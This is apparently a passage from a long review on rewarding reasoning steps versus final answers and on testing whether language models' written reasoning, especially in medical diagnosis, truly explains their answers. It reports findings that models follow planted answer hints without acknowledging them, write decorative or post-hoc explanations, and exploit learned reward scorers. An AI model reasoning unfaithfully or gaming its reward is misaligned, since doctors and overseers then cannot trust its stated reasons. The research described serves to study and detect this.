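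A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model predicts only whether the final answer is right. Suppose the breathless woman's doctors have found her clot and want to give her heparin, a drug that keeps clots from growing. She weighs 80 kg and needs 18 units per kilogram per hour, from a 500 ml bag that contains 25,000 units. How long will the bag last? The table shows three invented solutions, with the probability a process reward model might assign to each step being correct.

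| Step | Sound solution | Right answer, false step | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 × 18 = 1,440 units an hour (0.98) | 80 × 18 = 1,440 units an hour (0.98) | 80 × 18 = 1,440 units an hour (0.98) |
| 2 | 25,000 ÷ 500 = 50 units in each ml (0.97) | 500 ÷ 25,000 = 0.02 units in each ml (0.10) | 25,000 ÷ 500 = 50 units in each ml (0.97) |
| 3 | 1,440 ÷ 50 = 28.8 ml an hour (0.98) | 1,440 × 0.02 = 28.8 ml an hour (0.50) | 1,440 ÷ 50 = 2.88 ml an hour (0.05) |
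| 4 | 500 ÷ 28.8 = 17.4 hours (0.99) | 500 ÷ 28.8 = 17.4 hours (0.90) | 500 ÷ 2.88 = 174 hours (0.80) |
| **Product** | **0.92** | **0.04** | **0.04** |

A process reward model learns to predict people's marks for each step up to the first mistake. In the middle solution, annotators would reject step 2, because each milliliter contains 50 units. (0.02 is the number of milliliters per unit, so multiplying by it still gives the right rate.) An outcome reward model would be trained to treat all four steps of the same solution as correct. The solution on the right would train it only to recognize that something went wrong, although the first two steps are correct.

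The scores have worked well for picking the best of many finished solutions, but using them to reward the model that writes the solutions has proved harder.

### Two comparisons in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Some versions were trained to imitate solutions written by people. Others were given five worked examples in the prompt and then trained only on whether their own final answers were right. Each version generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. People then checked the reasoning in solutions that reached the right answer.

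| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
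| Copying, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training the model to copy people's solutions barely changed how often its answers were right, but it greatly reduced how often it reached right answers through faulty reasoning. Training on final answers needed much less human input, only a few characters per problem instead of a full solution.

The paper's best-known result is that faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. This drop doesn't show the effect of step labels, because the 14.0% came from an earlier and larger model, Google's PaLM, and the 3.4% came from a system that copied human solutions and then learned from an outcome reward model, without labels on individual steps. Replacing the outcome reward model with a process reward model changed little. Only 200 solutions were checked per system, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is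 about two solutions.

An outcome reward model did so well because it had learned to check steps without being trained to. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where a wrong step is less likely to lead to a wrong answer. In diagnosis, for example, there may be only four plausible diseases, so poor reasoning will often reach the right one.

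Sounder reasoning may also make it easier to tell which problems a system is likely to get wrong. When the systems could decline the 30% of problems that looked least certain, errors fell about fivefold in versions trained to imitate human solutions and threefold in a version trained on final answers. A hospital might value this ability more than average accuracy, because it could pass the doubtful cases to a doctor.

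Lightman and colleagues got a clearer result for step labels six months later. They used a model based on GPT-4 to write up to 1,860 solutions per problem for competition problems from a collection called MATH. On a representative set of 500 problems, choosing a solution by its step scores gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The advantage of step scores grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It also held on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics examinations, where choosing by step scores solved 72.9% and choosing by outcome scores solved 63.8%.

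### Why the two experiments disagree

The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of step supervision. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, while Lightman and colleagues had them for about 75,000. In the later experiment, a small amount of step supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which matches the earlier result. Step supervision did better than outcome supervision as the number of step labels grew.

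Harder problems probably contributed too, because when most attempts at a problem contain an error, learning where an attempt failed is more informative than learning only that it failed.

The main comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues had picked the solutions for step labelling, favoring wrong ones that their current scorer rated highly. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. So they also ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed. To make this affordable, they used their large process reward model instead of human annotators to supply the labels.

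Labels from an answer key did worst. Labels from the large reward model that gave one verdict per solution did better because they penalized right answers reached by bad reasoning. Labels for each step did best. Step supervision therefore helped both by exposing lucky answers and by showing where the mistakes were. This is the best evidence that checking steps can improve results, but it comes from a subject in which a trained annotator can nearly always tell whether a step is correct.

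### DeepSeek's return to final answers

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model by rewarding it only for its final answers, not for its reasoning steps. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong US high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began checking its work and trying alternatives without being shown how.

The developers had tried process reward models and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

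- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer to keep up is expensive.

The third problem also affects outcome reward models, which DeepSeek avoided for mathematics and programming. It checked answers with simple rules instead, which are harder for a model to exploit. DeepSeek's failure with step scores is consistent with the findings of Lightman and colleagues, who used their scorer only to choose among solutions from a model that wasn't learning from the scores. DeepSeek's developers agreed that step scores are good for choosing among solutions. They also cautioned that their failure didn't prove the method couldn't work.

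DeepSeek had mixed results from training a model on human-like reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for each stage of development. An early version trained on a few thousand examples of conversational, human-like reasoning scored 59.0% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 77.9% for the version trained on results. The early version was much better at following instructions and did better on competition programming problems, but it did worse on software-engineering tests. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower AIME score to the small number of examples. After further training, mostly on results, the finished model scored 79.8% on the AIME.

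Copying worked very well when the examples came from a stronger model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 800,000 responses generated with DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 72.6% on the AIME. A model of the same size that learned from its own results scored 47.0%. DeepSeek also reports that models trained to copy a stronger model consistently beat models trained on human-written data. One plausible reason is that the stronger model writes out far more of its reasoning than a person does. If experts stop spelling out intermediate causes, as the studies of doctors suggest, their written solutions may leave out steps a learner needs.

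### Step rewards in 2026

Most work on checkable tasks still rewards language models for their final answers, but research on rewarding steps has continued, partly by finding replacements for human annotators. Some developers label each step by restarting a model from it and counting how often the model succeeds. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label steps, then trains a scorer of ordinary written proofs on them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned step scorer is opaque and can be gamed, and proposes checking steps directly with a program. Medicine has nothing like Lean for most of its steps, so no program can prove, for example, that ordering a CT scan for the breathless woman was reasonable.

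Palandye, Glick and Kaul published a direct comparison, *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, in July 2026. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on the same kind of grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues had used.

| Reward | Correct answers | Logically valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
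| 90% steps, 10% final answers | 61.1% | 60% |

Step rewards produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract reports that they improved reasoning. Solutions from the steps-only model differed from the reference solutions by 6.5 steps on average, versus 3.6 for the model rewarded for answers, and often repeated or contradicted themselves. Each validity figure is based on only 45 problems, so the gap between 40% and 22% could be partly chance. The gap between 22% and 60% is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that even a small reward for the final answer helps keep the reasoning valid.

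The step reward here encouraged the model to imitate experts. A step earned credit if its calculation matched one in the reference solution, so a valid but different route would have lost marks, much as on the old patient management problems. Those reference calculations usually include the final answer, so the model was also rewarded in part for its results.

The accuracy result may not apply to larger models. A weak model that rarely reaches the right answer learns little from a reward for final answers, but it can still learn from partial credit. DeepSeek's early attempts to train smaller models on results alone also failed to improve their AIME scores.

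### Asking GPT-4 to think like a clinician

The simplest way to make a model reason like a doctor is to tell it to in the prompt. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), Savage, Nayak and colleagues wrote prompts for four styles of clinical reasoning, each with two worked examples. In the intuitive prompt, they asked the model to link symptoms and signs to diseases. In the analytic prompt, they asked it to work through what was going wrong in the body. In the third they asked for a differential diagnosis, and in the fourth for probabilities updated with each finding. For comparison, they also used an ordinary prompt for step-by-step reasoning that didn't specify a method.

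The researchers took diagnostic questions from practice material for the US medical licensing examination and removed the multiple-choice options. GPT-3.5 answered 518 questions and GPT-4 answered 498.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Probabilities (Bayesian) | 42% | 72% |

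None of the clinical prompt styles made a statistically significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the analytic and differential prompts than with the ordinary one. On 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 got 34% right with the differential prompt and 38% with the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reason differently from people, work out its answer first and fit the requested style afterwards, or already have been getting as much as possible from the case descriptions. The last explanation is hard to reconcile with the journal's cases, on which GPT-4 had plenty of room to improve.

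The Bayesian prompt's poor results are weak evidence about Bayesian reasoning, because the model was left to make up the frequencies that the Leeds program had counted from patients. One of the prompt's worked examples ends with a 55% probability of a heart attack and then diagnoses a different condition.

The written reasoning was still useful for spotting mistakes. In a sample of 100 GPT-4 responses, 65% of the wrong answers included a false logical statement, compared with 18% of the right ones. If 78% of answers are right overall, a response has about an 89% chance of being right without such a statement and about a 50% chance with one. A doctor who found a false statement would have good reason to recheck the answer, but rejecting every response that contained one would discard about as many right answers as wrong ones.

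### Reasoning aloud about patient records

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks using patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Averaged across the tasks, 82 of the models scored lower when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, or 8% of its score, and weaker models generally lost more. Among the 13 models that improved, the largest gain was 2.2 points.

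Longer reasoning was associated with larger losses, even when the researchers compared each model's answers with and without reasoning on the same items. Losses were smaller when the reasoning covered more of the medical terms in the original text. This may mean that models make mistakes when their reasoning departs from the record, although some records may simply be easier to follow.

This isn't strong evidence against copying how doctors reason. The prompts asked for generic steps, and many of the tasks involved finding, coding or summarizing information rather than diagnosis. Some of the scores measured how closely a model's wording matched a reference text. The result fits the finding that experts save explicit reasoning for hard cases. Picking a drug name out of a note probably doesn't need eight steps, and each extra step adds a chance of error.

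### Training on clinical steps

Training can change a model more than a prompt can. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to follow fixed sequences of steps for diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and decisions under uncertainty. For diagnosis, it had to analyze symptoms, assess physical findings, interpret tests and then narrow the differential, in at least eight steps of no more than ten words each. They later rewarded its responses to multiple-choice questions for accuracy, format and quality of reasoning. The model scored 87.1% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions.

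Another language model wrote the 107,033 examples of these sequences, so Gazal-R1 imitated a template for clinical reasoning more than it imitated actual doctors. The template resembles the old textbook advice to collect the facts first, which practicing doctors tend not to follow. A model can score well with the textbook order when the question already contains all the facts, but it might do poorly with that order if it had to choose the medical tests itself.

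Other developers have applied step scoring to medicine. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests how well reward models, including Yun and colleagues' Med-PRM (2025), judge the steps of medical reasoning. Med-PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and the benchmark accepts any step that scores at least 0.5. A scorer that recognizes faulty steps still might not improve diagnosis. To show an improvement, researchers would need an experiment like Lightman and colleagues', which compared answers selected from the same set by step scores, outcome scores and majority vote.

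The most informative medical study is *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to turn the recommendations in 841 clinical guidelines into 2,793 short programs. Hypothetical rules for the breathless woman's case might be that patients with a low clot-risk score need a scan only if their D-dimer is high, and that patients with failing kidneys need a scan without contrast dye. A program containing such rules can generate any number of imaginary patients, each with a correct answer and the exact steps that lead to it.

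About half of the roughly 10,000 training questions asked what would change if one fact were different. In one example, a woman with a low risk score had a CT scan with dye, and the model must say what she should have had if her kidneys were failing. The question leaves out her D-dimer result, so the model has to infer that it was high and then choose a scan without dye. The model first learned to copy written explanations of this kind of reasoning. The final stage of training rewarded correct answers in the required format, regardless of the reasoning behind them.

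Shen and colleagues compared the result with other ways of using guidelines. The table gives scores on MedQA and on MedCaseReasoning, a set of 897 published cases with diagnoses and reasoning written by clinicians.

| Model | MedCaseReasoning diagnoses correct | MedQA answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original 9-billion-parameter model | 32.7% | 73.2% |
| Same model trained on raw guideline text | 28.9% | 65.0% |
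| Same model rewarded by an AI judge for following guidelines | 37.7% | 75.7% |
| MedGuideX | 41.4% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.0% | 87.4% |

Shen and colleagues used scores on these two tests to choose their training recipe, which may have inflated the gains slightly. MedGuideX also improved by 3 to 4 percentage points on two sets of real hospital cases.

### Step recall and diagnostic accuracy

Step recall is the share of clinicians' reasoning steps that also appear in a model's explanation. On MedCaseReasoning, step recall was 62.77% for MedGuideX and 50.78% for GPT-5. Although its explanations resembled the clinicians' reasoning less closely, GPT-5, the larger model, diagnosed far more of the same cases correctly.

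This single comparison between two very different models can't show that recall is useless. GPT-5 probably knows much more medicine, which can make up for a less complete explanation. It would be more relevant to know whether training on guidelines raised recall and accuracy together, but we can't tell because the recall comparison leaves out the original 9-billion-parameter model.

Like a checklist that rewards thoroughness, recall also rises when a model mentions more of the expected steps and doesn't fall when it adds irrelevant or mistaken ones. Physicians who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred MedGuideX to GPT-5 in 77% of judgments that weren't ties. MedGuideX won 92% of these judgments on completeness but only 52% on clarity. The comparison used 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so it can't show whether better explanations go with better diagnoses.

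Savage and colleagues found that sound reasoning and right answers went together, but only among responses from a single model, GPT-4. An error in GPT-4's reasoning can therefore be a warning about that answer, even if the model whose explanations look most like a doctor's isn't the most accurate. In the mathematics experiments, too, accuracy didn't always rise with the quality of reasoning. Copying human solutions nearly halved faulty reasoning without much change in accuracy, and the small model rewarded for steps became more accurate as its reasoning got worse.

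### Copying, checking or just more medicine

A medical model trained on expert steps might improve because it copies experts, because something checks its steps, or because it has trained on more medical data. The table shows which studies can distinguish these causes.

| Study | Effect of copying experts | Effect of checking steps | Effect of extra medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Isolated, in mathematics | Isolated, with few labels | Not relevant |
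| Lightman and colleagues | Not tested | Isolated, in mathematics | Not relevant |
| Palandye and colleagues | Mixed with checking | Mixed with copying | Not relevant |
| Savage and colleagues | Isolated, for prompts only | Not tested | Held constant |
| Shen and colleagues | Partly isolated | Partly isolated | Partly isolated |
| Adly and colleagues (headline scores) | Mixed together | Mixed together | Mixed together |

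In Shen and colleagues' control test, raw guideline text made the model worse, so more medical text can't by itself explain MedGuideX's gains. But MedGuideX was also trained on thousands of questions, which might have helped even without any written steps. A version rewarded only for final answers did less well than the full recipe, which suggests that copying the explanations added something. However, the full recipe also included the questions about changed facts, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

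The effect of checking steps is equally hard to judge from this study. The version rewarded by an AI judge for following guidelines beat the original model, but it differed from MedGuideX in both its training data and its rewards. Copying explanations of a guideline's rules also differs from copying how a doctor reasons, because the rules are advice that experts have agreed on, and nobody claims that doctors go through them in that order with a patient.

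A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same patients. One copy would get only the diagnoses, a second would also get the doctors' written reasoning, and a third would write its own reasoning, which specialists would grade step by step. A fourth would get the diagnoses plus as much other medical text as the second copy got reasoning. The diagnoses used for training and testing would have to come from scans, operations or later illness rather than from the doctors.

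## Tests of whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

An experiment like that could show whether training on doctors' reasoning makes a model more accurate, but not whether the reasoning the model then writes produces its answers. Reading that reasoning won't show this either, however good it looks. Researchers test it by changing one thing and checking whether the answer changes, as the night doctor did by deleting a colleague's remark.

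Suppose a model writes four steps of reasoning about the breathless woman: her oxygen level is lower than at any earlier admission, her chest X-ray shows less fluid than usual, fluid therefore doesn't explain her breathlessness, and the most likely cause is a clot. The table shows three ways to test this reasoning.

| Change | If the answer becomes heart failure | If the answer is still a clot |
|---|---|---|
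| Delete the step about the X-ray and ask again | The step probably helped produce the answer | The model didn't use the step, or the other steps were enough |
| Rewrite the record so that the X-ray shows heavy fluid | The X-ray affects the answer, as the reasoning implies | The model ignores the X-ray, or her low oxygen is enough |
| Add a note that a colleague suspects heart failure | The note affects the answer, so faithful reasoning should mention it | The note doesn't decide the answer |

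An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one because it nearly always has a second explanation. But a changed answer can also mislead, since many models answer the same question differently on different runs. An experimenter therefore has to repeat each version or switch off the randomness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that deleting a step from the reasoning can leave text unlike anything the model would write, and this alone may change the answer.

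### Blanking out the facts a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical licensing questions from MedQA. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of removals changed the answer.

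Jiang and colleagues removed facts from the question and had the model reason afresh each time, although they describe this as removing steps of reasoning. The removals were also sometimes incomplete. One question described a baby boy with silver hair and repeated infections, who had a rare immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left the next sentence, which said he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so a model that relied heavily on this fact would still have had it.

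Removals lowered accuracy for all three models, by 2 to 8 percentage points, according to figures in the appendix to Afolabi and colleagues' paper. Afolabi and colleagues nonetheless report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and treat this as a sign that the reasoning was written to fit the answer. Their comparison uses two percentages with different bases. For ChatGPT, removals made 5% of right answers wrong and corrected 31% of wrong ones, but it had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. An average removal therefore made about 4.6 answers wrong and corrected about 2.5.

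The study's other main test is better evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The researchers added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%. The researchers searched the explanations for phrases that acknowledged the hint and found none in ChatGPT's or Gemini's. They found them in 51 of Claude's 100, but Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. A line announcing the correct answer is close to an instruction, so it isn't surprising that the models followed it, but a faithful explanation would still have mentioned it.

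### Editing the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger audit, with 14 models, four sets of multiple-choice medical questions and about 364,000 responses. They used 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the model's reasoning and 13 to the question. In one example, they asked a model which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

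The study's main figure comes from edits that changed the patient's age or sex, reversed a finding such as "reports fever", or changed a word describing severity. The table shows the results of these edits for the 11 models with public weights.

| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning didn't mention the edit | 16.6% | 72.9% |

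Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The 72.9% therefore counts against the models only because their reasoning didn't mention the new fact, and sometimes it didn't need to. If a patient's age doesn't affect which drug to give, a good doctor might not mention it either. The 16.6% is more worrying because in those cases the edit changed the answer with no sign of this in the reasoning.

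Two further tests don't depend on what the reasoning mentioned. When Xu and colleagues cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced a key word, the typical model's accuracy hardly changed, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points. But the models could still see the question, so they could have solved it again from scratch. The researchers also asked nine of the models to answer with no reasoning at all, and the typical model did slightly better that way. This is their most convincing result, because if a model does as well without writing anything, its answers to these questions probably don't depend on what it writes.

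Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it doesn't cause the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what caused the answer. They acknowledge that the 72.9% figure leaves out the three commercial models, whose reasoning they didn't store. The 11 models it covers have 7 to 14 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Two of them wrote only about 21 words of reasoning per question.

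### Deleting one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence from the reasoning itself, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer. They tested 16 models on up to six kinds of task. The table shows results for five of the models on medical questions.

| Model | Deletions that changed the answer | Accuracy |
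|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 1.7% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0% | 89.0% |
| o4-mini | 24.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 73.2% | 26.2% |

The paper opens with Claude's result on 486 questions, which is less surprising than it sounds because reasoning often ends with a sentence that names the diagnosis. Deleting any other sentence leaves that one for the model to read. A single sentence was enough for Claude to recover its answer 88.9% of the time.

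Sound reasoning can also include more reasons than it needs. Suppose the breathless woman had spent two weeks in bed before she fell ill. Her doctor might suspect a clot because of the bed rest and her low oxygen, and would still suspect one if either fact were missing. Both are real reasons, but neither would count as necessary in a deletion test.

Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, at most 1/k of its steps should matter. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive, only 0.1% of step deletions changed its answer, so they conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring the rate to zero, because when a deletion breaks one route, the other still leads to the answer.

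A high rate isn't necessarily good either. The two models in the table whose steps seemed to matter most were also wrong most often. Gemini's accuracy is suspiciously low, since Afolabi and colleagues measured 87% to 89% for the same model on questions from the same collection. On a task of sorting news stories, Basu and Chakraborty at first found that Claude was right only 27% of the time and that 73% of its steps mattered. After they fixed the program that read its answers, Claude's accuracy rose to 86% and the share of steps that mattered fell to 3.5%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute Gemini's medical results to real mistakes by the model, but a similar fault in the program would also produce low accuracy and a high rate.

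Deletions changed o4-mini's answers 74% to 88% of the time on the five non-medical tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. Medical exam questions list the possible answers, so a model that knows the subject may recognize the right one at once, as doctors do with routine cases.

Basu and Chakraborty also wrote simple reviews that contained either a single clue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. For three models whose written steps rarely mattered elsewhere, deleting steps changed 28% to 35% of answers when the clues conflicted and 3% to 18% when there was only one clue. The breathless woman's findings conflict, so written steps might well matter more in her case than in a typical examination question. All three medical audits used multiple-choice questions for these tests. Jiang and colleagues recommend extending the tests to differential diagnoses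 that models write in their own words, and running them alongside rubrics.

### Whether leaving out a cause makes an explanation false

Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it by other means. They want the answer to depend on the written steps, and the steps to include every critical cause of the answer. They also prefer the reasoning to be sound, but are less strict about this because a faithful account of unsound reasoning will itself be unsound.

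Their main reason for doubt is that a neural network does many things at once, while a chain of thought describes one step after another. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it relied partly on a stored estimate of what numbers of about that size add up to. The model got the right answer, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the textbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

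Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and checked the medical ones by hand. Fourteen of the 35 medical papers (40%) depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model worked, compared with 22% of papers overall. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, equates understanding a model's reasoning behavior with explainable AI.

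Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, answered an earlier version of this argument. They point out that any short explanation leaves things out, but what it does say can still be true. Their main experiments used small models and general-knowledge questions, though they report similar findings in larger models. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. Much of the same reasoning counted as faithful under other tests, such as making the model unlearn a step and checking whether its answer changed.

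Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many responses to each question. With the professor's hint, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 responses almost 90% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model was abbreviating, not hiding anything. But if every response were equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per response would produce that figure, and a doctor normally reads one response. The other two models stayed below 50%, and more samples made little difference when the hint was in the formatting or in hidden data.

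An explanation that omits a cause isn't necessarily false. How much the omission matters depends on the cause. A doctor reading about the breathless woman doesn't need to know everything that contributed to the model's answer, but does need to know if a colleague's remark decided it.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried a different test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar case. They drew cases from seven datasets, including patient records on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer and a set of moral dilemmas, and asked 18 models to choose between two answers to each case. Five models then predicted each model's answer to a second, slightly different case, once without seeing the explanation of the first answer and once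 after seeing it.

The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Average scores by topic ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants predict a model's answers, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

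Most of these gains don't come from a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The other model's explanation was therefore nearly as useful as the model's own. The small difference still suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

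Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors predicted the model's next answer incorrectly. For breast cancer, this was almost twice as likely when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. A doctor could reasonably use such explanations to form expectations about a model, but not to rule out a serious error in one patient's case.

### The standard for doctors

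Doctors might not pass these tests either, because they can't always report why a diagnosis came to mind. To find out what influences a doctor without asking, researchers can vary the facts in a series of written cases and fit a formula to the doctor's judgments, much as Goldberg did with psychologists. The protocol for *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* notes that such a formula will show which facts affected the judgment, though it may not describe what the doctor was thinking.

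*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* used this method with general practitioners in Ireland who assessed patients with chronic back pain. On average, the formulas explained 78% of the variation in a doctor's ratings of severity and 71% of the variation in ratings of future disability risk. The patient's motivation had more weight in the ratings of risk than in those of severity. A researcher could compare a formula like this with the doctor's own account, and might find that a doctor who claimed to ignore motivation was wrong.

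Barez and colleagues conclude that it is fair to ask more of models than of people, for three reasons. People in critical jobs have licences and leave records that others can check. Training can teach a model to keep its real aims out of its text, which doesn't normally happen to people. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's internal activity, but have no right to inspect a doctor's thoughts.

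The point about training is the strongest of these. The point about checking is weaker, because models are in one respect easier to test than doctors. A model can assess the breathless woman a hundred times, with a different fact changed each time and no memory of the earlier versions, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about models even if the standard is the same for both. Doctors and models should change their answers when the facts they cite change in ways that matter, and they should disclose influences that a colleague would want to discount, but they shouldn't have to list every cause of a judgment.

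### Rewarding the text that people use as evidence

Training a model to write reasoning that looks good can make that reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer. This is a problem for process supervision, because the steps that specialists grade during training are the same ones a doctor would later read to check the model. If specialists reward a careful paragraph on the case against heart failure, the model will learn to write one, whether or not it weighs that evidence. Developers who use process supervision need a separate check, such as changing facts in cases the graders never saw.

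*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that training only on results puts no direct pressure on the wording of a model's reasoning. The reasoning can still be unfaithful without that pressure. Basu and Chakraborty found that reasoning steps mattered most in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, but they also cite a study in which rewarding correct answers alone lowered a measure of faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

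Some researchers want to train models directly for faithfulness. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes rewarding reasoning that carries more information about the model's output, in the hope of restoring what earlier training removed. But in diagnosis, a chain of thought could carry all that information just by naming the disease. Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when deleting a step changes its answer. They reported that a very small model trained this way earned more reward, but they did not report whether its reasoning became more faithful. A model could also earn that reward by giving up a correct diagnosis of a clot whenever one of several good reasons for it was deleted.

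## Trials and surveys of trust among doctors and patients

A doctor who reads a model's reasoning, faithful or not, still has to decide whether to follow its advice. Surveys often measure how much doctors trust a model, but trust does harm when the model is wrong. A better goal is warranted reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The table shows the four possibilities for the breathless woman, who has a clot.

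| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model suggests a clot | Warranted reliance: a scan finds the clot | Under-reliance: she gets treatment for heart failure |
| Model suggests heart failure | Over-reliance: nobody looks for the clot | Warranted rejection: the doctor keeps looking |

Suppose a model is right with probability p. A doctor follows a share a of its right advice and a share b of its wrong advice, and finds the true diagnosis with probability q after rejecting wrong advice. The doctor's accuracy is then

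p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b) × q.

A doctor who follows 90% of right advice and only 30% of wrong advice can still be slightly less accurate than one who accepts everything the model suggests. If the model is right 80% of the time, and the doctor reaches the right answer half the time after rejecting wrong advice (q = 0.5), the doctor's accuracy is 79%, against 80% for accepting everything. If the model is right only half the time, the doctor's accuracy is 62.5%, against 50%. As models improve, doctors with the same habits gain less from catching errors and lose more from rejecting good advice.

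### Radiologists who saw a model's reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. Twenty-four worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, in one of three formats.

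| What the radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | Accuracy of the advice | Gain over working without AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
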